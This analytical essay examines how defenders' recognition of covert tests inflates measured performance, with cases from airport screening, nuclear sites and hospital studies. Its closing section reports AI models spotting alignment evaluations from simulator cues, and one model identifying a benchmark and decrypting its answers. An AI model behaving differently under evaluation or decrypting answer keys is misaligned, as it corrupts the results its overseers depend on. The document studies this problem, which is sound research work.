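Screeners at the airport in Jackson, Mississippi, knew in advance the gender and race of the testers who visited in February 2004, the types of weapon to look for and where in the bags to find them, AviationPros reported. TSA said colleagues on temporary duty at two other Mississippi airports had seen the testers there and talked about them afterwards.

| Warning | When | Where | Who | How |
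|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Secretary's agents, 2011 | The next day | The security room | Not revealed | The subject of the test |
| TSA email, 2006 | No dates | Airports around the country | A couple, partly described | Altered boarding passes, false identity cards |
| San Francisco, 2003–04 | As each test began | The checkpoint ahead of the tester | Full descriptions | Sometimes the hiding method |
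| Jackson, 2004 | Not reported | Checked and carry-on bags | Gender and race | Weapon and hiding place |
| Y-12 exercise, 2003 | The next day | Four targets, without their order | Not relevant | The attackers' plans |
| Y-12 written test, 2012 | A week ahead | Not relevant | Not relevant | Questions and answers |

Each detail defenders learn about a test in advance saves them work they would have to do against a real attacker. Passenger screeners who know only that testers are touring the country would have to stay alert for weeks to benefit, which would also help against real bombers. If they know the day, they can concentrate for one shift, and their supervisor can assign the best people to it. The result then shows only how well the best screeners do when they are trying hard. If managers also know the place, they can move staff there from other checkpoints, leaving those checkpoints weaker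 than usual.

Screeners who have a description of the tester can skip the hardest part of their job, which is picking out one dangerous bag among thousands of harmless ones. They can wait for that person and search until they find something. If they also know the hiding place, the test shows little about whether they could find a dangerous item on their own.

Although a warning makes a good result less informative, it can make a bad result more informative, because defenders who fail despite knowing what to expect would probably do no better against a surprise attack. People who had seen the results of the 2006 airport tests told Ervin that the results were dismal. This is hearsay, but if it is right, the email did not prevent the tests from revealing the weakness that the auditors were looking for.

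### Proposed remedies

Several of these leaks were discovered by luck or through an insider. An inspector happened to see a paper in a patrol vehicle, and a screener at San Francisco wrote a letter of complaint. At Y-12 in 2003, by contrast, the site manager could compare the result with a prediction. Writing down an expected score before each test is an easy way to spot results that look too good.

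Wackenhut had helped plan the Y-12 exercises in which its own guards were the defenders. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General asked the department to consider whether one contractor should both plan the exercises and defend in them, to add safeguards against leaks, and to take the findings into account when setting Wackenhut's fee. The National Nuclear Security Administration agreed. After the 2012 leak, the department's testers began using emails that recipients could not forward, and at least once they had test questions checked in person.

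In June 2008, the House of Representatives passed a ban on advance notice of covert tests at airports. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Catching Operational Vulnerabilities by Ensuring Random Testing Act of 2008* (2008) cited San Francisco, Jackson and the 2006 email as grounds for the ban. The bill would have let only people authorised by the head of TSA, the inspector general or the head of GAO learn of a covert test before it ended. TSA's own covert testers would generally have brought a "cover team" to vouch for them if anyone took them for a real threat, so nobody would have needed to warn the screeners for safety. A new version of the bill died in committee in 2009, according to LegiScan's *US HB2464* (2009).

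The ban would have clearly prohibited the San Francisco broadcasts, but it included no penalty. It would have done little about the 2006 message, which started with people outside the government. The bill also did not require anyone who learned of a leak to tell the testers.

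## How much recognition inflates a detection rate

A tip-off or a familiar face inflates a detection rate only if it helps the defenders catch the tester. If they recognise a share λ of the tests, the reported rate, R, is a weighted average of the unalerted rate p and the alerted rate q:

R = (1 − λ)p + λq

Subtracting p, the rate the owner is after, leaves the error:

R − p = λ(q − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that guards recognise 40 per cent of testers, and that they catch 90 per cent of the testers they recognise but only 30 per cent of the intruders they don't suspect are testers. In 100 tests, they catch 36 of the 40 testers they recognise and 18 of the 60 they don't. The reported detection rate is 54 per cent, but the guards would catch only 30 per cent of real attackers. The error of 24 percentage points is the share of tests recognised (0.4) multiplied by the 60-point gap between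 the two detection rates.

### Misleading trends and comparisons

A reported detection rate may rise only because more defenders are recognising the tests. If p stays at 0.30 and q at 0.90 while λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the reported rate goes from 0.36 to 0.60. A manager would see a large improvement, but a real attacker would get through as often as before.

By the same arithmetic, a manager who tightens secrecy can look worse even when the guards improve. Suppose λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while better training raises p from 0.30 to 0.40. The guards are now a third more likely to stop a real attacker, but the reported rate drops from 0.60 to 0.45.

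Testing with a second team that the defenders are unlikely to know, as TSA did with its headquarters teams, reveals part of the error. If guards recognise this outside team in 5 per cent of tests, it reports a detection rate of 0.33. The inside team's rate of 0.54 is 0.21 higher. This gap is slightly smaller than the inside team's true error of 0.24 because recognition also inflates the outside team's rate a little. If the two teams are equally skilled, the gap equals the difference in their recognition rates multiplied by (q − p).

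An owner who knows λ but not q can still put limits on p. Guards cannot catch more than 100 per cent of the testers they recognise, so p must be at least (R − λ)/(1 − λ). With a reported rate of 0.54 and a recognition rate of 0.4, the minimum is 0.23. If recognition never hurts the guards' performance, p is also at most 0.54. An announced test could narrow this range by giving a rough estimate of q, although guards who know only that a test is coming may do worse than guards who have recognised the tester.

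### Why dropping recognised tests doesn't work

Calculating the detection rate only from tests that guards didn't recognise could make it too low, because the guards who notice testers may also be better at noticing bombs.

Suppose half the guards are attentive. They catch 60 per cent of attackers unalerted and recognise 60 per cent of testers. The other half are inattentive, catching 10 per cent and recognising 10 per cent. Both groups catch 90 per cent of the testers they recognise. The true detection rate is the average of 60 and 10 per cent, which is 35 per cent. The results of 100 tests on each group would be:

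| Guards | Tests recognised | Of these, caught | Tests not recognised | Of these, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 60 | 54 | 40 | 24 |
| Inattentive | 10 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| Both groups | 70 | 63 | 130 | 33 |

Counting all 200 tests gives 96 catches, or 48 per cent. Dropping the recognised tests leaves 33 catches in 130, or about 25 per cent. The second rate is too low because most of the dropped tests were of attentive guards, so tests of inattentive guards make up more than two-thirds of those left.

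The true detection rate lies between the two figures if two assumptions hold. The first is that recognition never makes a guard less likely to catch the attacker, which keeps the higher figure from falling below the true rate. The second is that guards who recognise more testers are, on average, at least as good at catching attackers when they suspect nothing as guards who recognise fewer, which keeps the lower figure from rising above the true rate.

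The second assumption could easily fail. Veterans may recognise more testers than newcomers do but check X-ray images less carefully. If the veterans catch 10 per cent when unalerted and recognise 60 per cent of testers, and the newcomers catch 60 per cent and recognise 10 per cent, the true rate is still 35 per cent. But the rate across all tests is now about 60 per cent, and dropping the tests in which the tester was recognised lowers it only to about 45 per cent, which is still too high.

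Recognition should count towards λ only if it came before the decision to search. A screener who finds a device unaided, and only then sees that it came from a training kit, has made a genuine catch. Discarding such tests would remove catches but no misses, and so understate the detection rate. If every catch ended with the screener realising that the bomb was fake, the detection rate in the remaining tests would be zero.

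### Catching more without seeing better

Guards who suspect a test may catch more attackers simply because they are readier to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates this from a real gain in ability. When a screener checks bags by X-ray, the theory assumes that each image gives an impression of how suspicious the bag is. Bags containing bombs usually look more suspicious than harmless ones, but a tangle of chargers can look worse than a well-hidden device. The screener therefore needs a threshold, and searches any bag that looks more suspicious than that. Searching a bag with a bomb is a hit, and searching a harmless one is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

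Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the screener can tell the two kinds of bag apart. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions left by harmless and dangerous bags form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the formula:

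d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A screener with a d′ of 1.5 who finds 30 per cent of bombs has a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent, because the z of 30 per cent is −0.52 and subtracting 1.5 gives −2.02. To find 90 per cent of bombs by lowering the threshold alone, the same screener would have to accept a false alarm rate of about 41 per cent. Searches would rise from about 20 to about 410 in every 1,000 harmless bags, which no working checkpoint could sustain.

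A screener who recognises the tester needs to search only the tester's bag, so a test can produce a 90 per cent detection rate that the checkpoint could never achieve against an attacker whom screeners did not recognise.

False alarms may reveal whether screeners were warned of a test. If they know that a test is coming but not who the tester is, they will probably search more harmless bags than on other days. A high detection rate with no extra false alarms suggests either that the screeners were skilled or that they knew which bag to open.

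Sterchi and colleagues measured the trade-off with 31 professional screeners, who inspected 128 X-ray images, half of them showing a prohibited item. For some images they worked as they would at a checkpoint. For others, they were to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners barely changed their behaviour, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The other 21 became more suspicious, with these results:

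| | Working normally | Told to be more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, items familiar from training | 79% | 90% |
| Hits, unfamiliar items | 58% | 71% |
| False alarms | 9% | 25% |
| Average time to clear a harmless bag | 6.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |

Eye-tracking showed no clear change in how often the screeners looked at the prohibited item, so they probably got the extra hits by judging what they saw differently. Everyone knew they were in an experiment where dangerous bags were common, so the normal condition is a poor guide to detection on an ordinary day at an airport.

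The experiment also suggests that 41 per cent is too low. Prohibited items vary widely in how hard they are to spot, so the bell curve for dangerous bags is wider than the one for harmless bags, and each extra hit brings more false alarms than the simple formula predicts. In a second experiment, with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues found that z(hit rate) rose by only about 0.5 for each rise of 1 in z(false alarm rate). Several earlier studies found about 0.6. Even at 0.6, going from 30 to 90 per cent hits would raise false alarms from 2 per cent to about 84 per cent, if the pattern holds that far.

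### Rare targets

Screeners set a high threshold on ordinary days partly because they almost never see a bomb. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in a series of experiments that people searching for an object miss it more often when it seldom appears. Making the object rare can push the miss rate from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent or more, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). The paper combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people facing rare targets raised their threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity.

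The true effect may be smaller. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which can happen when researchers don't publish weak results. The shift was also stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and screeners who clear a bag seldom learn that. But the effect could also be larger at airports, because most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of images, and bombs are far rarer than that. Players of a mobile game about airport screening found only 27 per cent of items that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that difference may be because players were less familiar with the rarest items.

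Recognising a test reverses the effect, because the screener goes from thinking a bag is almost certainly harmless to thinking it almost certainly contains a fake bomb. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert tried something close to this in a simulated baggage search where 98 per cent of the bags contained a target. The threshold moved the other way and false alarms rose, according to the abstract quoted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010).

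Much weaker information might be enough. In the simple model with a d′ of 1.5, a screener who rationally balanced misses against false alarms would go from catching 30 per cent of bombs to catching 90 per cent if bombs became about 15 times as likely. A rumour that testers are at the airport raises the chance of meeting a bomb, real or fake, by far more than that. People don't adjust so neatly, but even a vague warning might raise the hit rate.

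Improved detection can also last after its cause is gone. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that Wolfe's team gave airport screeners several sets of images with few banned objects and then one with many. The screeners did better at finding the objects in the set with many, and still did better when the objects became rare again. A screener who recognises one tester may therefore do better against the next, even without recognising that one. If so, the detection rate would still be too high after excluding the tests in which screeners recognised the tester, compared with the rate on a day without testers.

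### Estimating the recognition rate

The organisation can estimate λ by asking defenders after a shift whether they thought a test was under way. Some will say yes because they recognised the tester and others because they are guessing. It can separate these groups by asking the same question after shifts without a test.

Suppose 50 per cent of guards say yes after a test and 20 per cent say yes when there was none. If guards who don't recognise a test say yes as often as guards who weren't tested, then 0.50 = λ + (1 − λ) × 0.20, where λ is the share of tested guards who recognise the test. This gives λ = 0.375. The raw 50 per cent would therefore overstate recognition, and subtracting 20 from 50 would understate it.

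Medical researchers have a similar problem. In a blinded trial, some patients receive a treatment and others a placebo or sham procedure, and the patients are not supposed to know which they got. Researchers can ask patients to guess, then summarise the answers in a "blinding index". *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares the three available indices.

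The James index runs from 0, when everyone guesses correctly, to 1, when everyone says "don't know" or everyone guesses wrongly. Because it weights "don't know" answers heavily, it can hide a failure of secrecy. If 100 guards are questioned after a test and 100 after a quiet shift, and all of them guess at random, the index is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if half of each group know the right answer and the rest say they don't know. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the same numbers of patients.

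The Bang index is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, calculated separately for each group. It is misleading when people favour one answer whatever happened. In an acupuncture trial that Petroff and colleagues discuss, 33 patients who had real acupuncture thought it was real and 11 thought it was a sham, while 36 of those who had the sham thought it was real and 9 did not. The index was 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, which looks like a failure of blinding, although similar shares of both groups thought their acupuncture was real. Guards would probably favour "no test", since most shifts have none.

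Petroff and colleagues propose a simpler index, the share of treated patients who think they had the treatment minus the share of untreated patients who think so. For guards, this is the 50 minus 20 per cent in the example above. The index suits covert tests best because it is not affected by a general tendency to give one answer and works even if there are many more quiet shifts than tests. Petroff and colleagues would not let people answer "don't know", because the meaning of that answer depends too much on who is asking. In their heart trial, 29 per cent of patients at one hospital answered "don't know", compared with 72 per cent at another. Without that option, people who dislike guessing may not answer at all. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also note that there is no agreed value at which the index should cause concern.

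The estimate also needs many answers. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the simple index is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Even a smaller error in λ can substantially change the value of p that the owner calculates from it. With a reported rate of 0.54 and q at 0.90, a λ of 0.3 implies that p is 0.39, while a λ of 0.5 implies that p is 0.18.

A harder problem is that the result influences people's guesses. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, studied women who had either a procedure meant to help them conceive or a sham version of it. They randomly assigned the women to guess which they had received either early on or about three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant. Among the late guessers who had received the real procedure, all 9 who had become pregnant guessed correctly, compared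 with 29 of the 57 who had not. Yet the trials found no evidence that the procedure affected pregnancy. A guard who has just found a fake bomb may likewise claim to have suspected the tester from the start, while one who missed it has a strong reason to deny any suspicion.

Medical researchers have not solved this. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* cites a review in which only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported checking whether the blinding had worked. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* says that CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials, dropped its requirement to report these checks because nobody could tell whether patients' guesses about their treatment were a cause or a result of their improvement.

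Unlike doctors, security testers can send some testers through with nothing prohibited in their bags and ask the guards afterwards whether they noticed a test. Because there is no bomb to find, the guards' answers can't be influenced by whether they found it. This would show whether guards recognised the tester's face, story or behaviour, but not whether they would recognise the device. The questions could also make guards watch for tests, and Lensen and colleagues warn that repeated questioning may have the same effect in tests that use patients. Questioning a few guards at a time, on randomly chosen shifts, would be safer.

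The organisation can check the test material for cues by asking people who are not being tested. Many airports use software that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from one European airport. The screeners judged 34 per cent of them unrealistic, either because of a visual flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would have put the item there. They judged 65 per cent of the images unrealistic when the item was among loose belongings in a tray, and 8 per cent when it was in a bag.

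Screeners at that airport caught 88 per cent of the inserted images, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how well they would detect real threats. If screeners had recognised all the unrealistic images as tests and caught every one, the formula for the minimum value of p gives a detection rate of about 82 per cent for the others, so the unrealistic images would have inflated the overall rate by about 6 points. The raters had more time than a screener at work and were looking for flaws, so they probably noticed more flaws than screeners would. But they could report only flaws they were aware of, and screeners may respond to subtler ones without realising it.

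### When recognition lowers the score

Recognition can also lower the detection rate, as when a bank's security analysts dismiss an intrusion as a test. If they would report 60 per cent of intrusions when they don't suspect a test but only 20 per cent when they do, and they recognise 40 per cent of tests, the reported rate is 44 per cent. This understates protection by 16 points, so the rate from all tests is no longer an upper limit on the true detection rate.

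Testers can see how defenders' behaviour changed if they record separately whether the defenders noticed the attack and whether they acted on it. For example, alerting analysts might raise the share of intrusions they notice from 50 to 90 per cent, but cut the share of those they report from nearly all to a third. The overall reporting rate would then fall from just under 50 per cent to 30 per cent, and that figure alone would not show that the analysts had been watching more closely.

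Defenders may also mistake a real attack for a test. If they dismiss one real intrusion in ten as a drill, p overstates the owner's protection, because it describes only defenders who suspect no test. A covert test can't measure this error directly, because every attack in it is a test. Shifts without a test give some indication, since they show how often defenders wrongly believe a test is under way. An organisation can limit the danger by requiring staff to respond in full to every attack until the control team tells them to stop.

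## Measured differences between warned and unwarned performance

Recognition inflates a detection rate in proportion to the gap between q and p. Security agencies usually classify both values, but hospitals are more open, and medical researchers have published many comparisons of how staff work when they know someone is checking and when they don't.

### Actors posing as patients

A standardised patient is an actor trained to present the same illness and life story to every doctor. Medical schools use these actors openly in examinations. Researchers also send them to clinics unannounced to test doctors covertly.

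Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004), in *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*, sent two unannounced actors to each of 56 trainee family doctors. The actors played problem drinkers who had come about high blood pressure or insomnia. When asked afterwards, the trainees said they had spotted the actor in 45 of 104 visits (43 per cent). They scored substantially higher in those visits, on a checklist and on an overall rating.

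Trainees mostly recognised the actors by who they were and how they behaved. Some "did not act like a drinker", and some came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients. Trainees in inner-city clinics recognised more of the actors than trainees in middle-class areas did.

Better doctors might be better at spotting actors, just as attentive guards may notice more testers. Kahan and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing visits to the same trainee, and trainees still did better when they had recognised the actor. But good work may sometimes have led to the recognition. A trainee who asks many questions about drinking has more chances to hear an unconvincing answer, and would then score well and recognise the actor even if recognition had no effect on performance.

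The trainees had done well on knowledge questions about problem drinking before the visits, and most felt responsible for screening and counselling patients. But only 18 per cent thought that problem drinkers would often respond to brief counselling. Kahan and colleagues concluded that poor care for these patients was not entirely due to a lack of skill, because the trainees showed more skill once they knew someone was assessing them.

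Other researchers report much less recognition. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found three studies that gave a rate, and it was 3 per cent. Some figures may be low because of how researchers measured recognition. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online consultations in China, the researchers counted recognition as zero because no doctor voiced any suspicion, but a doctor who suspected a fake patient may have seen no reason to mention it.

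Pharmacists in *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices* were supposed to telephone the researchers whenever they suspected an actor, giving the date, the time and the drug they had sold. This procedure records suspicion more reliably, but it also warns every pharmacist that actors are coming. The researchers planned to drop the visits in which pharmacists recognised the actor, and dropping them can bias the result in either direction.

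### What doctors know and what they do

A covert visit shows what a clinician does, but not whether a poor result comes from ignorance or neglect. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, actors presenting symptoms of diabetes made 97 visits to village clinics and township health centres in rural China. On average, the clinicians completed only about 5 of 29 recommended questions and examinations. Of the clinicians who gave a diagnosis, 80 per cent correctly identified diabetes, but only 34 per cent of clinicians who proposed a treatment got it fully right.

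The "know-do gap" is the difference between what clinicians say they would do in a described case and what they do when an actor presents it. Researchers measure it by giving the same clinicians the same case in both forms. Rethans and van Boven (1987), in *Simulated patients in general practice*, used this design with 48 general practitioners, who saw an actor with symptoms of a urinary infection and received a similar case in writing two months later. If a doctor lists a question on paper but didn't ask the actor, the omission probably wasn't due to ignorance. But asking a question in a busy clinic takes time and effort that listing it on paper doesn't, so the gap reflects more than the effect of knowing about a test.

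Using actors in both conditions avoids that problem. *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) combined two earlier studies that had used the same actors and cases. In one, the actors visited 111 qualified specialists in internal medicine unannounced. In the other, 59 fourth-year medical students knew that they were examining actors.

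The specialists' odds of planning appropriate care were 0.43 times the students' odds. If the students had planned it correctly 60 per cent of the time, for example, the specialists would have done so about 39 per cent of the time. The specialists were also less likely to follow up a hint of illness (an odds ratio of 0.45) or a hint about the patient's circumstances (0.66, with a margin of error that almost included no difference).

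Schwartz and colleagues regard these figures as a minimum estimate of the effect of an announcement, because specialists ought to be better than students. The main weakness is that the two conditions involved different people in different settings. The students saw their actors in a medical school's test centre, whereas the specialists were in their own practices, with other patients to see. Some of the gap may come from this difference in setting.

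### Hospitals during inspection week

The Joint Commission, an American accreditation body, has inspected hospitals without notice since 2006. Its inspectors come every 18 to 36 months and stay for a week, according to AcademyHealth, a health research organisation. A hospital that loses its accreditation may have to close. Staff know once the inspectors have arrived, so an unannounced inspection shows how a hospital performs when its staff are alert but have had no time to prepare for that particular visit.

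In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller describes a Harvard-led study of patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. The patients were on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Of those admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. Across the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks, that is roughly 290 fewer deaths. The adjusted gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points, but with a wider interval, from 0.03 to 0.74. To check whether chance could explain the overall result, the team shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real dates gave a bigger fall in deaths than 99.5 per cent of the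 shuffles.

The main weakness is that nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infections with *Clostridium difficile*, deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital and two measures of patient safety showed no significant change. Miller reports that the researchers suggested staff were more vigilant in general, which is plausible but untested.

The study may also understate the effect of the inspectors' presence. Hospitals train staff in "survey readiness" and know roughly when an inspection is due, so care in the neighbouring weeks may already have been better than usual. The 30-day period also continues long after the inspectors have left.

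### Announced against unannounced inspections

In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) used a randomised trial at 23 Danish public hospitals to test whether advance notice helps hospitals hide their faults, a question the Harvard-led study doesn't answer. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the inspectors and let it assume that the inspection would take place in the two days before. The inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months earlier at the other 12.

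The inspectors made 16,202 ratings against 113 performance indicators. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0 per cent of ratings at unannounced inspections and 96.5 per cent at announced ones. The unannounced group did an estimated 0.6 percentage points worse, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better. The two groups also did not differ significantly on the standards most critical to patient safety.

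The trial's result is good evidence against the difference of five percentage points that the researchers had expected, but a smaller one could still matter. Only 3.5 per cent of ratings at announced inspections fell short, so if the true difference were 2.5 points, unannounced inspections would find about 70 per cent more failures. Ratings from the same hospital also resembled each other much more than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, so the 16,202 ratings contained less information than the same number of independent ratings would have.

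The trial's biggest weakness is that the hospitals had nothing at stake. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare. Many Danish doctors already resented the paperwork inspections involved. Ehlers and colleagues could not verify rumours that managers had deliberately done nothing. The trial therefore shows that notice made little difference when hospitals had little reason to prepare.

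By contrast, an Australian pilot indicated that more organisations would fail at short notice than had failed their previous inspection, according to Ehlers and colleagues. This compared inspections at different times, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. After another trial in 2017, Australia made short-notice assessments compulsory for all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Such an assessment might give a hospital 48 hours' warning, which is enough time to tidy a ward but not to retrain its staff.

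### Hand-cleaning with an auditor in view

Hospitals usually send an auditor to watch whether staff clean their hands. Electronic dispensers make it possible to compare what staff do with and without an auditor present. The change in people's behaviour when they know they are being watched is called the Hawthorne effect.

Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, tracked hand hygiene dispensers and auditors in two units of a Canadian hospital for eight months. Staff used dispensers 3.75 times an hour within sight of an auditor and 1.48 times an hour out of sight. The dispensers near the auditor had recorded 1.07 uses an hour the week before, and 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditor arrived. Because most of the increase came after the auditor arrived, it is unlikely that auditors had simply chosen busy times.

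Dispenser use inside patients' rooms did not change significantly. The study's main weakness is that it counted how often staff used the dispensers but not how often they should have. It also covered only two units of one hospital.

Later studies found the same pattern. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) studied two transplant wards in Toronto, and *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) studied a German intensive care unit. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* used sensors in two rooms of a Brazilian intensive care unit to measure how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have.

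| Study | Measure | No auditor | Auditor present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srigley and colleagues | Uses per dispenser per hour | 1.07 to 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Vaisman and colleagues | Uses per hour in the room nearest the auditor | 3.98 | 9.86 |
| Rahe and colleagues | Uses per patient per hour, 7 to 8 am | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| *Comparing human to electronic observers* | Share of occasions when staff should clean their hands | 40.3% | 70.6% |

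The Brazilian figures come closest to p and q, and they are about 30 percentage points apart. However, the lower figure includes nights, when staff may behave differently for reasons unrelated to warning.

Rahe and colleagues tried to correct an observed rate for the effect of the observer. A student who openly watched staff in ten sessions found that they cleaned their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions when they should have. The researchers reduced that rate by 24 per cent, to 53 per cent, to estimate the true rate. But their own counts fell by a third, from 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student there to 2.6 without, which would make the true rate about 47 per cent. Both estimates assume that staff needed to clean their hands equally often whether or not the student was there.

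The effect also depended on who was watching. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded rates of 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit over the years, compared with the student's 70 per cent. Staff may have tried harder for someone whose opinion mattered to them.

Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies, whose methods they judged poor, and could extract an effect from six. These effects ranged from 4.2 to 65.3 per cent, with a median of 35.6 per cent. One research team acknowledged that staff might have recognised its covert auditors, which would make the measured effect too small.

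The range also mixes different kinds of measurement. For the transplant wards, Purssell and colleagues report an effect of 16.4 per cent, which is probably a difference in percentage points. They also report 4.08 uses an hour before an audit and 5.72 during it, a rise of 40 per cent. Both percentages seem to describe whole wards, where the effect was weaker than in the room nearest the auditor.

The smallest effect, 4.2 per cent, came from an intensive care unit. Purssell and colleagues suggest that staff in high-risk units are more aware of the need for clean hands and so have less room to improve. The German and Brazilian units don't fit this explanation, because their staff cleaned their hands much less often when nobody was watching.

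### From hospitals to checkpoints

Many of these results fit the rule that being watched changes behaviour most when people neglect an easy task, and less when skill or equipment limits performance. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, an expert review, similarly lists low initial compliance and ease of compliance among the factors that influence the Hawthorne effect.

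Hand-cleaning fits the rule well because staff know how to do it, it takes seconds, and they often skip it. In the German unit, the auditor's presence made staff use the dispensers more often but didn't significantly change how much disinfectant they took each time, which was already close to the recommended 3 ml. The Danish result also fits, since hospitals that already met 96 per cent of the standards had little left to improve. However, the lack of any incentive explains that result equally well.

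Medical consultations fit the rule less well, because interviewing a problem drinker takes skill, yet the trainees did much better when they recognised the actor. The rule holds only if it applies to the separate steps of a job rather than to the whole job. For example, asking how much someone drinks is easy to do and easy to leave out, even if knowing what to do with the answer is hard.

The inspection study also doesn't clearly support the rule. Mortality fell most in major teaching hospitals, which probably have the most skill and equipment. Arguably, attention was the main thing those hospitals had left to improve, but the rule could also have explained a larger fall elsewhere, so this result doesn't test it. If inspections mainly improved easy, neglected tasks such as hand-cleaning, one might also expect fewer *C. difficile* infections, but there was no significant fall.

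In security, the rule suggests that a general warning will help most with routine steps, such as checking the date on a boarding pass or challenging a stranger who has no badge. It should help less with finding a well-hidden device in an X-ray image, although a warned screener may still find more by searching more bags. An organisation could check this by scoring each step separately in announced and unannounced tests and asking guards beforehand what they are supposed to do. If guards can describe a step and perform it when warned, but skip it on an ordinary day, they are neglecting it.

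The rule fails when defenders recognise the tester. A doctor who realises that a patient is an actor still has to diagnose the illness the actor is presenting, but a screener who recognises a tester only has to search that person's bag. The gap between p and q could therefore be much larger at a checkpoint than in a clinic, even for the devices that are hardest to find.

The hospital studies also suggest how long an observer's effect lasts. In the transplant wards, it disappeared within about an hour after the auditor left, and in the German unit hand-cleaning fell back as soon as the session ended. If screeners behave the same way, an official standing at one checkpoint would inflate that checkpoint's results without making the airport safer for the rest of the day. But a vague rumour about testers may affect screeners for longer, because they can't see when the testing ends as they can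 with a visible auditor.

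## AI models that recognise a test

Unlike people, who may recognise a tester by sight, a language model can detect a test only from cues in its instructions, a user's messages and the output of any tools it uses. Here p is the share of cases in which the model behaves acceptably when it doesn't suspect a test, q is the share when it does, and the error is still λ(q − p). Doctors and screeners mostly did better when alerted, but q was higher than p in some experiments on models and lower in others.

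### What gives a test away

Many tests of models are alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend and keeps to the limits they set. Evaluators often automate these with Petri, an open-source tool in which a second language model reads a description of a scenario, writes the user's messages and invents the result of every command the tested model runs.

The simulator often does this badly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that without enough guidance the simulator could invent suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results and play an unconvincing user.

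The pace of a scenario can also make a model suspect a test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household jobs for a robot. Each job pairs an innocent instruction with a hidden hazard, such as a Salmonella culture among the items to put in a fridge meant for chemicals. In early versions the hazard appeared immediately, and models often suspected a test. Alt now gives each model one or two harmless jobs first, so that the hazard appears partway through a shift.

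Simulated computer systems are harder to make convincing, because a model can check one detail against another. For example, a digital signature made up by a simulator will usually fail the mathematical check that real signatures pass. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in simulated hacking exercises. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent, and each of the other models in less than 10 per cent.

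Models can also recognise published tests. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the test and decrypted the answers. That inflates the score, much as the leaked test paper at Y-12 could have.

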